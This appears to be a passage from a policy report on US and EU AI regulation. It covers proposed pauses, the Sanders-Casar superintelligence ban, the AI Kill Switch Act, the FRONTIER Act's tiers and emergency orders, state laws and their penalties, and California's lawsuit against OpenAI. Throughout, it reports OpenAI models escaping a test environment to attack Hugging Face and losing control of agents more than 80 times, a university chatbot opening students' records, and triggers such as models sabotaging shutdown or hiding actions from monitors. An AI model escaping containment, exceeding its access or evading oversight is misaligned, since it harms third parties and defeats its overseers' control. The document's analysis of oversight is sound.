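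But a gradual release requires an orderly end to the pause. If the agreement collapsed, or a government walked out of it, nobody could raise the threshold in stages, and the chips would be ready to use. Scher and colleagues concede that this could leave other countries little time to react. Destroying the chips and the factories would give them a decade or more, but people would lose AI services they already use. The treaty's drafters preferred to keep the chips and rely on inspections. The objection is strongest against a short halt to training that leaves chipmaking and research alone, like the one the 2023 open letter requested. It applies less to pacing, because developers keep using new chips and ideas as they go.

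### The Sanders and Casar bill

A bill now before Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would limit AI development directly. Introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in September 2026, it would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy an AI that exceeds human cognitive abilities across most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. Their earlier summary, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also covered systems that merely match people across a broad range of tasks.

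The bill would also pause work on advanced AI, generally defined as any system trained with at least 10^25 operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and safety rules in place. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that during the pause nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one that had not yet been released. After the pause, developers would need the department's authorisation to develop such a system and its approval to deploy it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The department could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet or disable it.

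Casar told reporters that the bill he and Sanders proposed to ban AI superintelligence targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. It does so by forbidding a list of "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The sponsors promise an immediate halt to "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans" in a press release reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face what the sponsors call the corporate death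 penalty.

A ban on capabilities avoids the problem of a compute threshold becoming outdated, since a deceptive model is illegal however little compute was used to train it. But someone must decide which models have the banned traits, and some products on the market may already have them. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI in use today has the traits they would ban. The sponsors' press release supports this reading, warning that AI models can already get around restrictions to hack into computers and can automate research to build smarter AI. The sponsors may welcome the removal of such models, in which case their bill would be much stricter than the draft treaty, which lets people keep using the AI they have.

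The bill is still in committee. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) considered it unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress, though some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it. Its chances improved somewhat in November, when Democrats won both chambers. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, wants a pause and a ban to top the party's agenda from the first day. But by Lau and colleagues' count, Democrats will have 56 senators, short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster and the 67 needed to override a veto. Trump told the United Nations in September that his administration would encourage superintelligence and "not rein it in".

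### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, on 23 July, days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down", according to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

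The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use that ability after an incident. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists the triggers, which include an AI system that sabotages a shutdown instruction, hides its actions from monitoring, or causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage through unintended conduct. The order would have to be proportionate to the danger, so officials might first tell the company to restrict access or reduce the system's computing power. The company would carry out the order itself, and officials could check compliance by audit or inspection. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’* reports penalties of up to $2 million a day for violations and up to $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order. The FRONTIER Act, another House bill, also provides for emergency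 orders.

The Kill Switch Act would give officials a clearer power than the export law they stretched to cover Fable 5 in June, but it would do little to slow development. It sets no general limit on training, and the government could intervene only after something had gone wrong. According to Anadolu Agency, the bill covers companies that offer an AI system to outside users and earn at least $500 million a year from it. The act might therefore not apply to a developer that keeps a model for its own research.

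The bill's compute threshold is also likely to rise as computing gets cheaper, because the bill covers systems whose training would cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, that sum buys roughly 1.8 × 10^26 operations, and if the price halves, it buys twice as many. A model could then fall below the threshold without being any less dangerous. Lawmakers could fix this by letting an agency adjust the figure every year, as the Sanders and Casar bill does with its own threshold.

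## Can rules be made fast enough to matter?

Neither the Sanders and Casar bill nor the AI Kill Switch Act is law, and AI will keep improving while Congress considers them. But legislatures can make some rules fairly quickly. California, for example, took about a year to get from a bill to enforceable duties on frontier developers. Rules take much longer when a new agency first has to write standards and license inspectors, and the most capable models could change a lot in that time.

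### Oversight without a slowdown

Anna August, who audits AI systems for a living, thinks governments should not wait for a pause. No company or country can afford to stop first, argues August (2026), in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, so a pause will probably never come. August proposes three legal requirements instead:

1. Developers register frontier models before deploying them.
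2. Developers report incidents within a period that the law fixes.
3. Independent auditors examine testing environments as well as released products.

None of these asks anyone to slow down. The race would continue, but outsiders could see what was happening in it.

August's main example comes from a university that commissioned an audit of its chatbot. The chatbot was supposed to answer general questions, such as those about the academic calendar, but it had started opening students' personal records. The engineers fixed the problem but made no official record of it, because no rule required one. August calls this a near miss, the kind of event that a reporting system is meant to catch before something worse happens. The EU's AI Act would not have required a report, for three reasons: a chatbot that answers general questions is not a high-risk system under the act, the duty to report serious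 incidents with high-risk systems does not start until December 2027, and a near miss that harms nobody does not count as a serious incident. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents since August 2025, but that duty does not apply to a university that runs a chatbot.

August's demand for audits of testing environments responds to the July attack on Hugging Face, which began inside an OpenAI test. OpenAI's teams had seen warning signs for weeks before anyone outside the company found out. Even the AI Kill Switch Act, which the attack prompted, might not have covered it, because the bill counts an incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

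These duties avoid much of the prisoner's dilemma, because a developer that files a report loses little ground to its rivals. But a report can't halt training, so someone also needs the power to do that if an auditor concludes that a model is too dangerous to keep training. Using that power would slow at least one developer. Registration before deployment would also come too late if the developer's staff were already using the model to build its successor.

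### Rules written too early or too late

David Collingridge described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, governments can easily change how it develops but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

In *Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk* (2023), Steven Sinofsky, who once ran Microsoft's Windows division, attacked an order that President Biden had just signed and warned against acting too early. He thought AI was so new, with so few products in use, that officials had no real problems on which to base their rules.

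The EU's experience partly supports this warning. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and built it around particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. Legislators had to add separate rules for general-purpose models during negotiations. In the US, Biden's order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but lawmakers in several states copied the threshold. Nobody had shown that models become dangerous at that threshold, and it becomes less suitable as training gets more efficient.

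Sinofsky's argument was stronger in 2023 than it is now, when more than a billion people use AI and developers have real incidents to report. Waiting also has a political risk, according to Dean Ball's *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate*. Ball, the former White House official who later criticised the handling of GPT-5.6, favours fairly light rules. He feared that officials who denied the danger would panic once AI's potential for catastrophe became obvious, and regulate much more strictly than he thinks necessary. On this view, passing a modest law early makes that overreaction less likely.

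The dilemma is also less severe for some rules than for others. If a legislature requires incident reports and they turn out to be useless, companies have wasted some time on paperwork and the legislature can repeal the requirement. A mistaken ban on a training method could hold back useful research for years. August's requirements carry little of that risk, and lawmakers would be able to use the resulting reports to decide what to regulate next.

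### How long AI laws have taken

The table shows how long governments have taken to move from a proposal to the first duties.

| Measure | First proposed | Signed or adopted | First duties apply | Time from proposal | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | About 12 months | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | About 22 months | Yes |
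| Illinois's SB 315 | In the session that began in January 2025 | July 2026 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | At most two years, or three for audits | Yes |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | April 2021 | June 2024 | December 2027 | More than six and a half years | Yes |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Not a bill | September 2026 | 31 December 2026 | Three months from signing | No |

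The figure for California depends on where one starts counting. Legislators added the safety provisions to SB 53 only in July 2025, less than six months before they took effect. But those provisions replaced a stricter bill, SB 1047, which legislators had introduced in February 2024 and the governor vetoed that September. California took almost two years if one counts from the introduction of SB 1047. The EU's figure includes a deliberate postponement, since legislators had originally set August 2026 as the starting date for the high-risk rules.

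The accord was quick because no legislature had to pass it. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The commitments are voluntary, so a company that misses the deadline would break its promise to the president without breaking the law. Even so, the accord may bring auditors into all six companies at least a year before the Illinois law requires any.

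At the pace METR has measured since 2023, the tasks AI agents can handle become almost seven times as long in the 12 months that California took, and more than 30 times as long in the 22 months that New York took. This growth matters less for some duties than for others. A law that requires developers to report stolen weights is just as useful when the stolen model is more capable. But a fixed limit on training, or a list of dangerous abilities to test for, can become outdated before it takes effect.

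### From a draft to the FRONTIER Act in seven weeks

The main federal bill on frontier AI shows that Congress can draft a bill quickly and then take a long time to act on it. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. A single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*), so they divided it up and introduced the safety rules separately as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, seven weeks after the draft.

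The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. Developers in each tier have all the duties of the tier above it in the table.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
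| Large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly audit; register with the Commerce Department |
| Very large frontier developer | Over the same period, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent | Admit a licensed verification organisation, which reports at least every six months |

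The yearly auditor would check whether a company follows its own safety framework, while the verification organisation would judge whether the framework is good enough. Under the bill's standard, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, and the verification organisations would propose how to measure both. These organisations would also assess risks from models that a developer uses only internally. A company must pass both the revenue and the spending test to reach a higher tier, so a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but nothing to sell would stay in the lowest tier.

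The bill would put into law much of what August wants. It makes loss of control of a model a reportable incident, with no exception for tests, so an escape like the one at OpenAI would probably qualify, although the bill doesn't define "loss of control". The incident in which a chatbot opened students' files would not qualify. The bill would require companies to register themselves, but not their individual models.

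### What would apply on the first day, and what would wait

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write most of the detailed rules. The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) lists three sets of rules due within 180 days of enactment: minimum requirements for safety frameworks, a licensing system for verification organisations, and criteria for when a changed model needs a new report. The Under Secretary would have to publish each proposal, consider public comments and issue a final rule. Agencies often need more than a year to finish an important rule, and the bill sets no penalty for missing the deadline.

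The duties would therefore start at different times. Developers would have to publish a report on each new model as soon as the bill became law. The department would have 180 days to open a channel for incident reports. Safety frameworks, audits and registration would be required after a year. The largest developers would not have to hire a verification organisation until a year after the department first licensed one with the capacity to take them on.

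If the department issued its licensing rules on the last permitted day and granted a licence the same day, the largest developers would have until day 545, about a year and a half after enactment, to hire a verifier. If the trend since 2023 continued, AI agents could by then complete tasks about 18 times as long as those they could complete at enactment. The duty to hire a verifier would never begin if the department never licensed anyone.

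Rulemaking under the FRONTIER Act might well be slow. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the bill never mentions the government's existing centre for testing AI models, which the June draft would have put in charge. It doubts that a new office would do better. The Commerce Secretary would choose the Under Secretary without Senate confirmation. The bill lets the department charge fees to cover the register but provides no money for the rest of the work.

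The bill also lets the Under Secretary raise its compute threshold but not lower it. More models would therefore fall outside the law as training became more efficient, unless Congress lowered the threshold.

### Emergency orders

Section 8 of the bill contains the one power that could work within days and needs no new rules. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order could cover a company's development and internal use of the model as well as its release, and would normally extend to new versions and to later models trained largely on its outputs. The process would run as follows:

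1. The Secretary makes a preliminary finding and issues a provisional order. The developer normally gets advance notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the Secretary can skip this if the danger is too close.
2. The order takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts for up to 45 days. No court can review it during that time, except on constitutional grounds.
3. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide.
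4. After that, the Secretary can issue a final order with written reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each, with a new finding based on the facts at the time.
5. The developer can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, but the order stays in force unless the court suspends it.

A company that broke an order would face a penalty of up to $10 million per violation, with each day counting as a new violation. Anyone who wilfully broke an order, or directed others to, could receive a fine of up to $1 million and 10 years in prison.

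How often a Secretary could use this power depends on how they interpret a loose definition. The bill describes a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute in certain ways, such as by helping someone make a weapon, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk only as one that is "present or impending". Read literally, this could cover a model that has a real chance of causing a disaster one day, even if no disaster is close. A Secretary reluctant to use the power could equally decide that no model qualifies. Verification organisations would have to alert the Secretary to an imminent danger within 72 hours, but the Secretary would not have to act.

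The section would also bar federal officials, including the president, from restricting a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk in any other way. Officials could probably no longer use export law for that purpose, as they may have done with Fable 5 in June, when they gave Anthropic no detailed reasons. A developer would get a hearing, written reasons and an end date for the order. This would be the first US law under which officials could openly halt the development of a particular model, but they would have to renew the halt every three months and could not use it to slow the whole industry.

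### Whether federal law should replace state law

The FRONTIER Act would also preempt (override) some state laws. The draft described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) would have done this for three years. The bill as introduced would preempt laws on fewer subjects (risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting), but with no end date. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, told a panel on 1 December that "three years is a lifetime in AI". He was criticising the three-year clause, which has since been dropped, but his objection applies even more to preemption with no end date.

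The bill could also leave a gap between state and federal rules. It gives no starting date for preemption, so states would presumably lose their powers on enactment, but federal law would not require developers to have a safety framework for another year. Trahan's office told Saxena that the bill would federalise the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. California might therefore have to stop enforcing an existing duty before the federal one begins, unless courts decide that a ban on "new substantive obligations" spares older laws.

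Technology companies mainly want uniform rules. Matt Schruers, who leads the trade group CCIA, argues that conflicting state rules are hardest on small businesses. His group estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly because faster AI adoption would raise tax revenue. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cautions that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. Neither argument applies well to frontier laws, because they affect only a few companies, none of them small in the usual sense.

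States have been faster than Congress, though the White House can sometimes stop them without a preemption law. Fiefia's own bill would have required developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations to report safety incidents, and the largest of them to publish safety plans. It passed a Utah House committee without dissent. In February, White House officials wrote to the leader of the state Senate calling the bill "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

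Trahan has since changed position. On 19 November she published an outline under which federal law would set a minimum and states could keep stricter rules. This would probably close the gap, because California could go on enforcing its law until the federal duties started. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) asks who would decide whether a state law is "more protective", and lawyers could argue about that for years.

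### The bill's prospects and its rivals

The bill was drafted quickly, but its passage has been slow. In August Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic cosponsor, hoped that a committee would amend and approve it in September. After the attack on Hugging Face, he also wanted to add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). By mid-September Obernolte was hoping only for a hearing in November, and told a conference that the process was "frustratingly slow". At the start of December Trahan was still rewriting the bill. If it has not passed by 3 January 2027, it will lapse with the current Congress, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

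Democrats will then control both chambers, which helps Trahan but may drive away the bill's Republican supporters. Lau and colleagues report that her new version would expand incident reporting and add audits and disclosure for recursive self-improvement, and that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. She may go ahead without him, but her party will be four votes short of ending a Senate filibuster, and Trump could veto the bill. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring counts 11 cosponsors from both parties and expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

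Preemption makes a compromise difficult. Many companies and Trump officials want it, but the conservative Republican Chip Roy called it a "non-starter" in June, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation also objects to it, and criticises the lack of any route for whistleblowers in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. The rest of the bill is less divisive. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, told Saxena that large developers and safety advocates both support disclosure and outside audits. A narrow law on those two therefore looks more likely than the whole bill.

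Other proposals differ mostly in who could stop a model and when. Anthropic had been circulating a confidential draft bill in Congress until Politico published it on 16 October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only after showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. Safety advocates considered this weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November by the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler, would have the National Security Agency (NSA) examine powerful models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes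 Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

| Proposal | Check before release | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No government approval; licensed verifiers assess the largest developers | The Commerce Secretary, with a court review afterwards |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators without licences | A court, at the government's request |
| American AI Security Act | NSA review of 30 days, which officials can extend by 30 | Officials, if the developer does not follow the NSA's recommendations |
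| AI Kill Switch Act | None | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after an incident |

Anthropic's draft has the strongest protection against an arbitrary official, but it would be slower in an emergency because government lawyers would have to convince a judge while the model kept running. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary act first and defend the decision later, which is better for a danger that could spread within hours, provided the Secretary uses the power honestly.

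### What happens when an agency misses its deadline

Congress often sets a deadline for an agency to write rules, and the agency often misses it. Until the rules are written, companies have no new duties and may have a reason to drag out the process. Someone can sue to force the agency to finish, but that also takes time. Legislators can avoid this delay with a default rule that takes effect if the agency misses the deadline.

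US hazardous waste law shows how the threat of a ban can speed up rulemaking. In 1976 Congress gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 18 months to write its main hazardous waste rules, and the agency took about three and a half years. In 1984 Congress set deadlines for the EPA to decide how companies must treat different groups of hazardous wastes before disposal, the last of them in May 1990. If the agency missed the deadline for a group, companies would be banned from burying or dumping those wastes on land. Lawyers called these provisions "hammers". Chemical companies that would normally have welcomed a delay now needed the agency to finish, because the ban would cost them more than the treatment rules. The EPA issued its rules for each group at or close to the deadline.

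A default can also favour companies. Under the American AI Security Act, a developer could release its model if the NSA failed to finish the review on time. US drug law worked the same way before 1962. Such a rule stops an understaffed agency from blocking products by accident, but it also lets officials who dislike regulation approve everything by doing nothing.

The FRONTIER Act lists what a safety framework must cover, so large developers would have to publish one after a year even if the Under Secretary had written no rules. But verification, another of the Act's main duties, depends on a licence that the department might never grant. Congress could guard against this by requiring the largest developers to admit government evaluators if no private organisation had a licence by a certain date. The companies would then have good reason to help the department finish its licensing rules.

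Hammers are still subject to Collingridge's dilemma, because legislators have to choose the default in advance. The EPA's hammers worked partly because chemists already understood the wastes on the list and knew how to treat many of them. A default that banned the release of any unreviewed model would be much riskier, since nobody yet knows how to show that a frontier model is safe, and officials could shut down the industry by failing to write a rule. A default that required developers to admit an inspector or publish their test results would do little damage even if legislators had chosen badly.

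## Would the penalties in today's laws make companies comply?

Even a law that takes effect in time achieves little if companies can afford to break it. California can fine a frontier developer at most $1 million for one violation of SB 53, which is about what OpenAI takes in every ten minutes. Such a fine may persuade a company to publish a document, but it is unlikely to make one delay a profitable release. Governments can also impose sanctions that cost companies far more, such as ordering a model off the market. US officials used two such sanctions against Anthropic in 2026, but neither was a punishment for breaking a safety law.

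### What the laws require

California, New York, Illinois and the EU have passed laws on frontier models. Illinois's SB 315 is structured mostly like the California and New York laws, but it also requires outside audits. Legislators in California and New York considered this requirement too, but dropped it before their bills became law, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier rules by the think tank CSIS. The table shows the California, New York and EU rules for the largest developers.

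| Law | Main duties | Who enforces it | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days | The state Attorney General, by suing | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | The state Attorney General, by suing | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
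| EU AI Act, rules for the most powerful general-purpose models | Test models; assess and reduce serious risks; report serious incidents; protect models against theft | The European Commission | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The full text of the California law, reprinted as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes some further duties. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of any catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and must not make misleading statements about how they manage such risks. The fines apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must also publish a report and disclose incidents, but the act sets no fine for failing to do so.

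### A company's own plan or an outside standard

SB 53 requires developers to follow safety plans they write themselves. Suppose one company promises two months of outside testing before each release, another promises "appropriate testing", and both test a new model for a week. The first company has broken the law, but the second probably hasn't, even though it did no more testing. If the law instead required a month of testing, both would have broken it.

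Under SB 53, a company that finds a promise in its plan inconvenient can also legally weaken it, as long as it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days. The disclosure still has some value, because the public and the company's rivals learn what it has given up.

The EU rules come closer to setting an outside standard. A developer must assess and reduce the risks, and the Commission may find the developer's precautions inadequate even if the developer kept every promise it made. But the act sets no numerical limit on risk, and the voluntary code of practice that most developers use to show compliance again has each company write its own framework.

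Developers hold much of the technical expertise, which is one reason to start with companies' own plans. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with many contributors, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy, in which companies design and disclose their own precautions and the state checks their claims. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point, because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

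The drawback is that a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. The Future of Life Institute recently found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models came close to certain dangers, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Competition alone could explain this, and nobody has shown that SB 53 contributed. But a law that fines companies for breaking their promises, and sets no minimum for what they must promise, gives them another reason to avoid ambitious ones.

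### When breaking a rule pays

Economists usually analyse deterrence by comparing what a company gains from breaking a rule with what it can expect to lose. A company that cares only about money does better by breaking the rule when

G > p × F

where G is the extra profit from breaking the rule rather than obeying it, p is the chance of punishment and F is the penalty. If a company would gain $1 billion (an invented figure) and has a 20% chance of being punished, the penalty has to exceed $5 billion to deter it.

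A 20% chance of punishment is not especially low. A regulator that discovered 60% of violations, sued in 60% of those cases and won 55% of its lawsuits would punish about 20% of all violations.

OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026, according to The Wall Street Journal. The table compares several penalties with that figure. The last column shows the largest gain each penalty would deter if the chance of punishment were 20%.

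| Penalty | Share of a year's revenue | Time OpenAI takes to earn it | Largest gain deterred |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million, once | 0.002% | About 10 minutes | $200,000 |
| $3 million, once | 0.006% | About half an hour | $600,000 |
| $1 million a day for a year | 0.7% | Under 3 days | $73 million |
| 3% of turnover ($1.5 billion) | 3% | 11 days | $300 million |
| $5 billion | 10% | About 5 weeks | $1 billion |

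SB 53 does not specify whether a violation that lasts a year counts as one violation or 365. Counting each day separately would make the fine much larger, but even then it would be less than 1% of OpenAI's revenue.

The EU fine is the only one in these laws that grows with the company. It lags behind the growth of a company expanding as fast as OpenAI, though, because the Commission calculates it from the previous financial year's turnover. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was roughly $13 billion, so a fine imposed in 2026 could not exceed about $400 million. With a 20% chance of punishment, a fine of that size would deter OpenAI from breaking the law for a gain of up to about $80 million.

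Whether these amounts are enough depends on the rule, since G varies widely. Publishing a framework costs a company almost nothing, so a $1 million fine is probably adequate. Reporting an embarrassing incident costs more, since it may alarm customers and invite lawsuits. Keeping a promise that delays a release can be very expensive. If skipping a safeguard let OpenAI release a model four weeks earlier, and this raised its revenue by 5% during those weeks, it would take in about $190 million more. Even if only half of that were profit, the penalty would need to be nearly $500 million to outweigh it at a 20% chance of punishment.

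The formula leaves out much of what makes companies obey the law. Executives may dislike lawbreaking, employees may resign over it, and a finding that a company lied about safety could drive away customers who would never have noticed the fine. Major developers published safety frameworks before any law required them to, and OpenAI halted its most capable training in September without a legal order. Companies won't necessarily break the rules routinely when fines are low, but their compliance then depends mostly on reputation and goodwill, which are least dependable when a rival is about to take the lead.

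### Complaints and lawsuits so far

Officials have been fairly active against AI developers in 2026, but mostly under older laws.

| When in 2026 | Who acted | What they did | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| By February | California's Attorney General | Investigated xAI and told it to stop | Sexual images made with its Grok chatbot |
| February | The Midas Project, a watchdog group | Publicly accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 | Safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex |
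| By November | Florida and other states, at least eight in all | Sued OpenAI | Harm to ChatGPT's users |
| 3 August | Fifteen state attorneys general, led by Iowa's | Told OpenAI to keep evidence and stop certain tests | Attack on Hugging Face |
| 24 August | Alabama's Attorney General | Announced a subpoena to OpenAI | The same attack |
| September | California's Attorney General | Served a subpoena on OpenAI | The same attack and other incidents |
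| September | The FTC | Disclosed an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers | Dangers to consumers, including rogue agents |
| 16 November | California's Attorney General | Sued OpenAI | Unsafe testing and misleading assurances |

None of these investigations has yet led to a reported fine under a frontier AI law. The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) describes the xAI case and reports that the Attorney General's office was also building in-house expertise through an AI oversight programme. CNA's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* mentions the FTC inquiry, which covers the whole industry.

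The Midas Project's accusation is the only one in the table based on SB 53. It was a public allegation, although it is often called a complaint, and a private group could not have sued because the act allows only the Attorney General to seek a fine. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February and the first that OpenAI rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's published framework required special safeguards at this rating against a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety work, and that OpenAI had not applied them.

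OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also operate independently for long periods, and that it believed this model could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for that ability. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and saw no ambiguity. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

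The case shows how a company can use vague wording in its own plan as a defence. SB 53 excuses false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to follow the plan. A court would therefore have to decide what the plan meant, and the company would argue for the lenient reading. The law would be easier to enforce if courts interpreted ambiguous promises against the company that wrote them, as they often do with insurance contracts.

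Another weakness is SB 53's threshold for reporting incidents. State officials said OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face did not meet it, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Under the act, losing control of a model is a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. KQED also points to an exception for safety evaluations, but in the act's text that exception applies only to incidents in which a model deceives its developer. The injury requirement is the larger obstacle to reporting because it would exclude a purely digital attack even outside a test, unless the damage exceeded the act's $1 billion threshold for catastrophic damage.

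OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen the law. Its proposal would require developers to monitor models during training and testing for behavior that could breach another company's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Governor Gavin Newsom has since signed two bills on AI safeguards and ordered research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

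### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued over the Hugging Face attack on 16 November. The title page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws and not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and public nuisance law covers conduct that endangers the public.

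Bonta alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment and ignored signs that they had escaped, while assuring the public that it was monitoring them closely. According to the complaint, OpenAI also broke its own internal policies, answered subpoenas with little more than public information, and admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI has said that it is cooperating and that every major developer faces the same problem.

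The state is seeking $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, OpenAI would owe $200,000, or about two minutes of revenue. But judges can count violations of this law in other ways. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading people about pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 communications. If OpenAI's safety assurances misled millions of Californians, the total could in principle reach billions of dollars. The older law might deter companies better than SB 53, although nobody can predict the amount before the trial.

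### Court orders and bans

A court order may be the most useful thing California could win. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Attorney General Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. The changes would include better monitoring and secure testing environments. Such an order, called an injunction, can forbid a practice before it does more damage, and a company that defies it is in contempt of court. SB 53 provides only fines against a developer that ignores its own safety plan, so the Attorney General needs another law to get an injunction.

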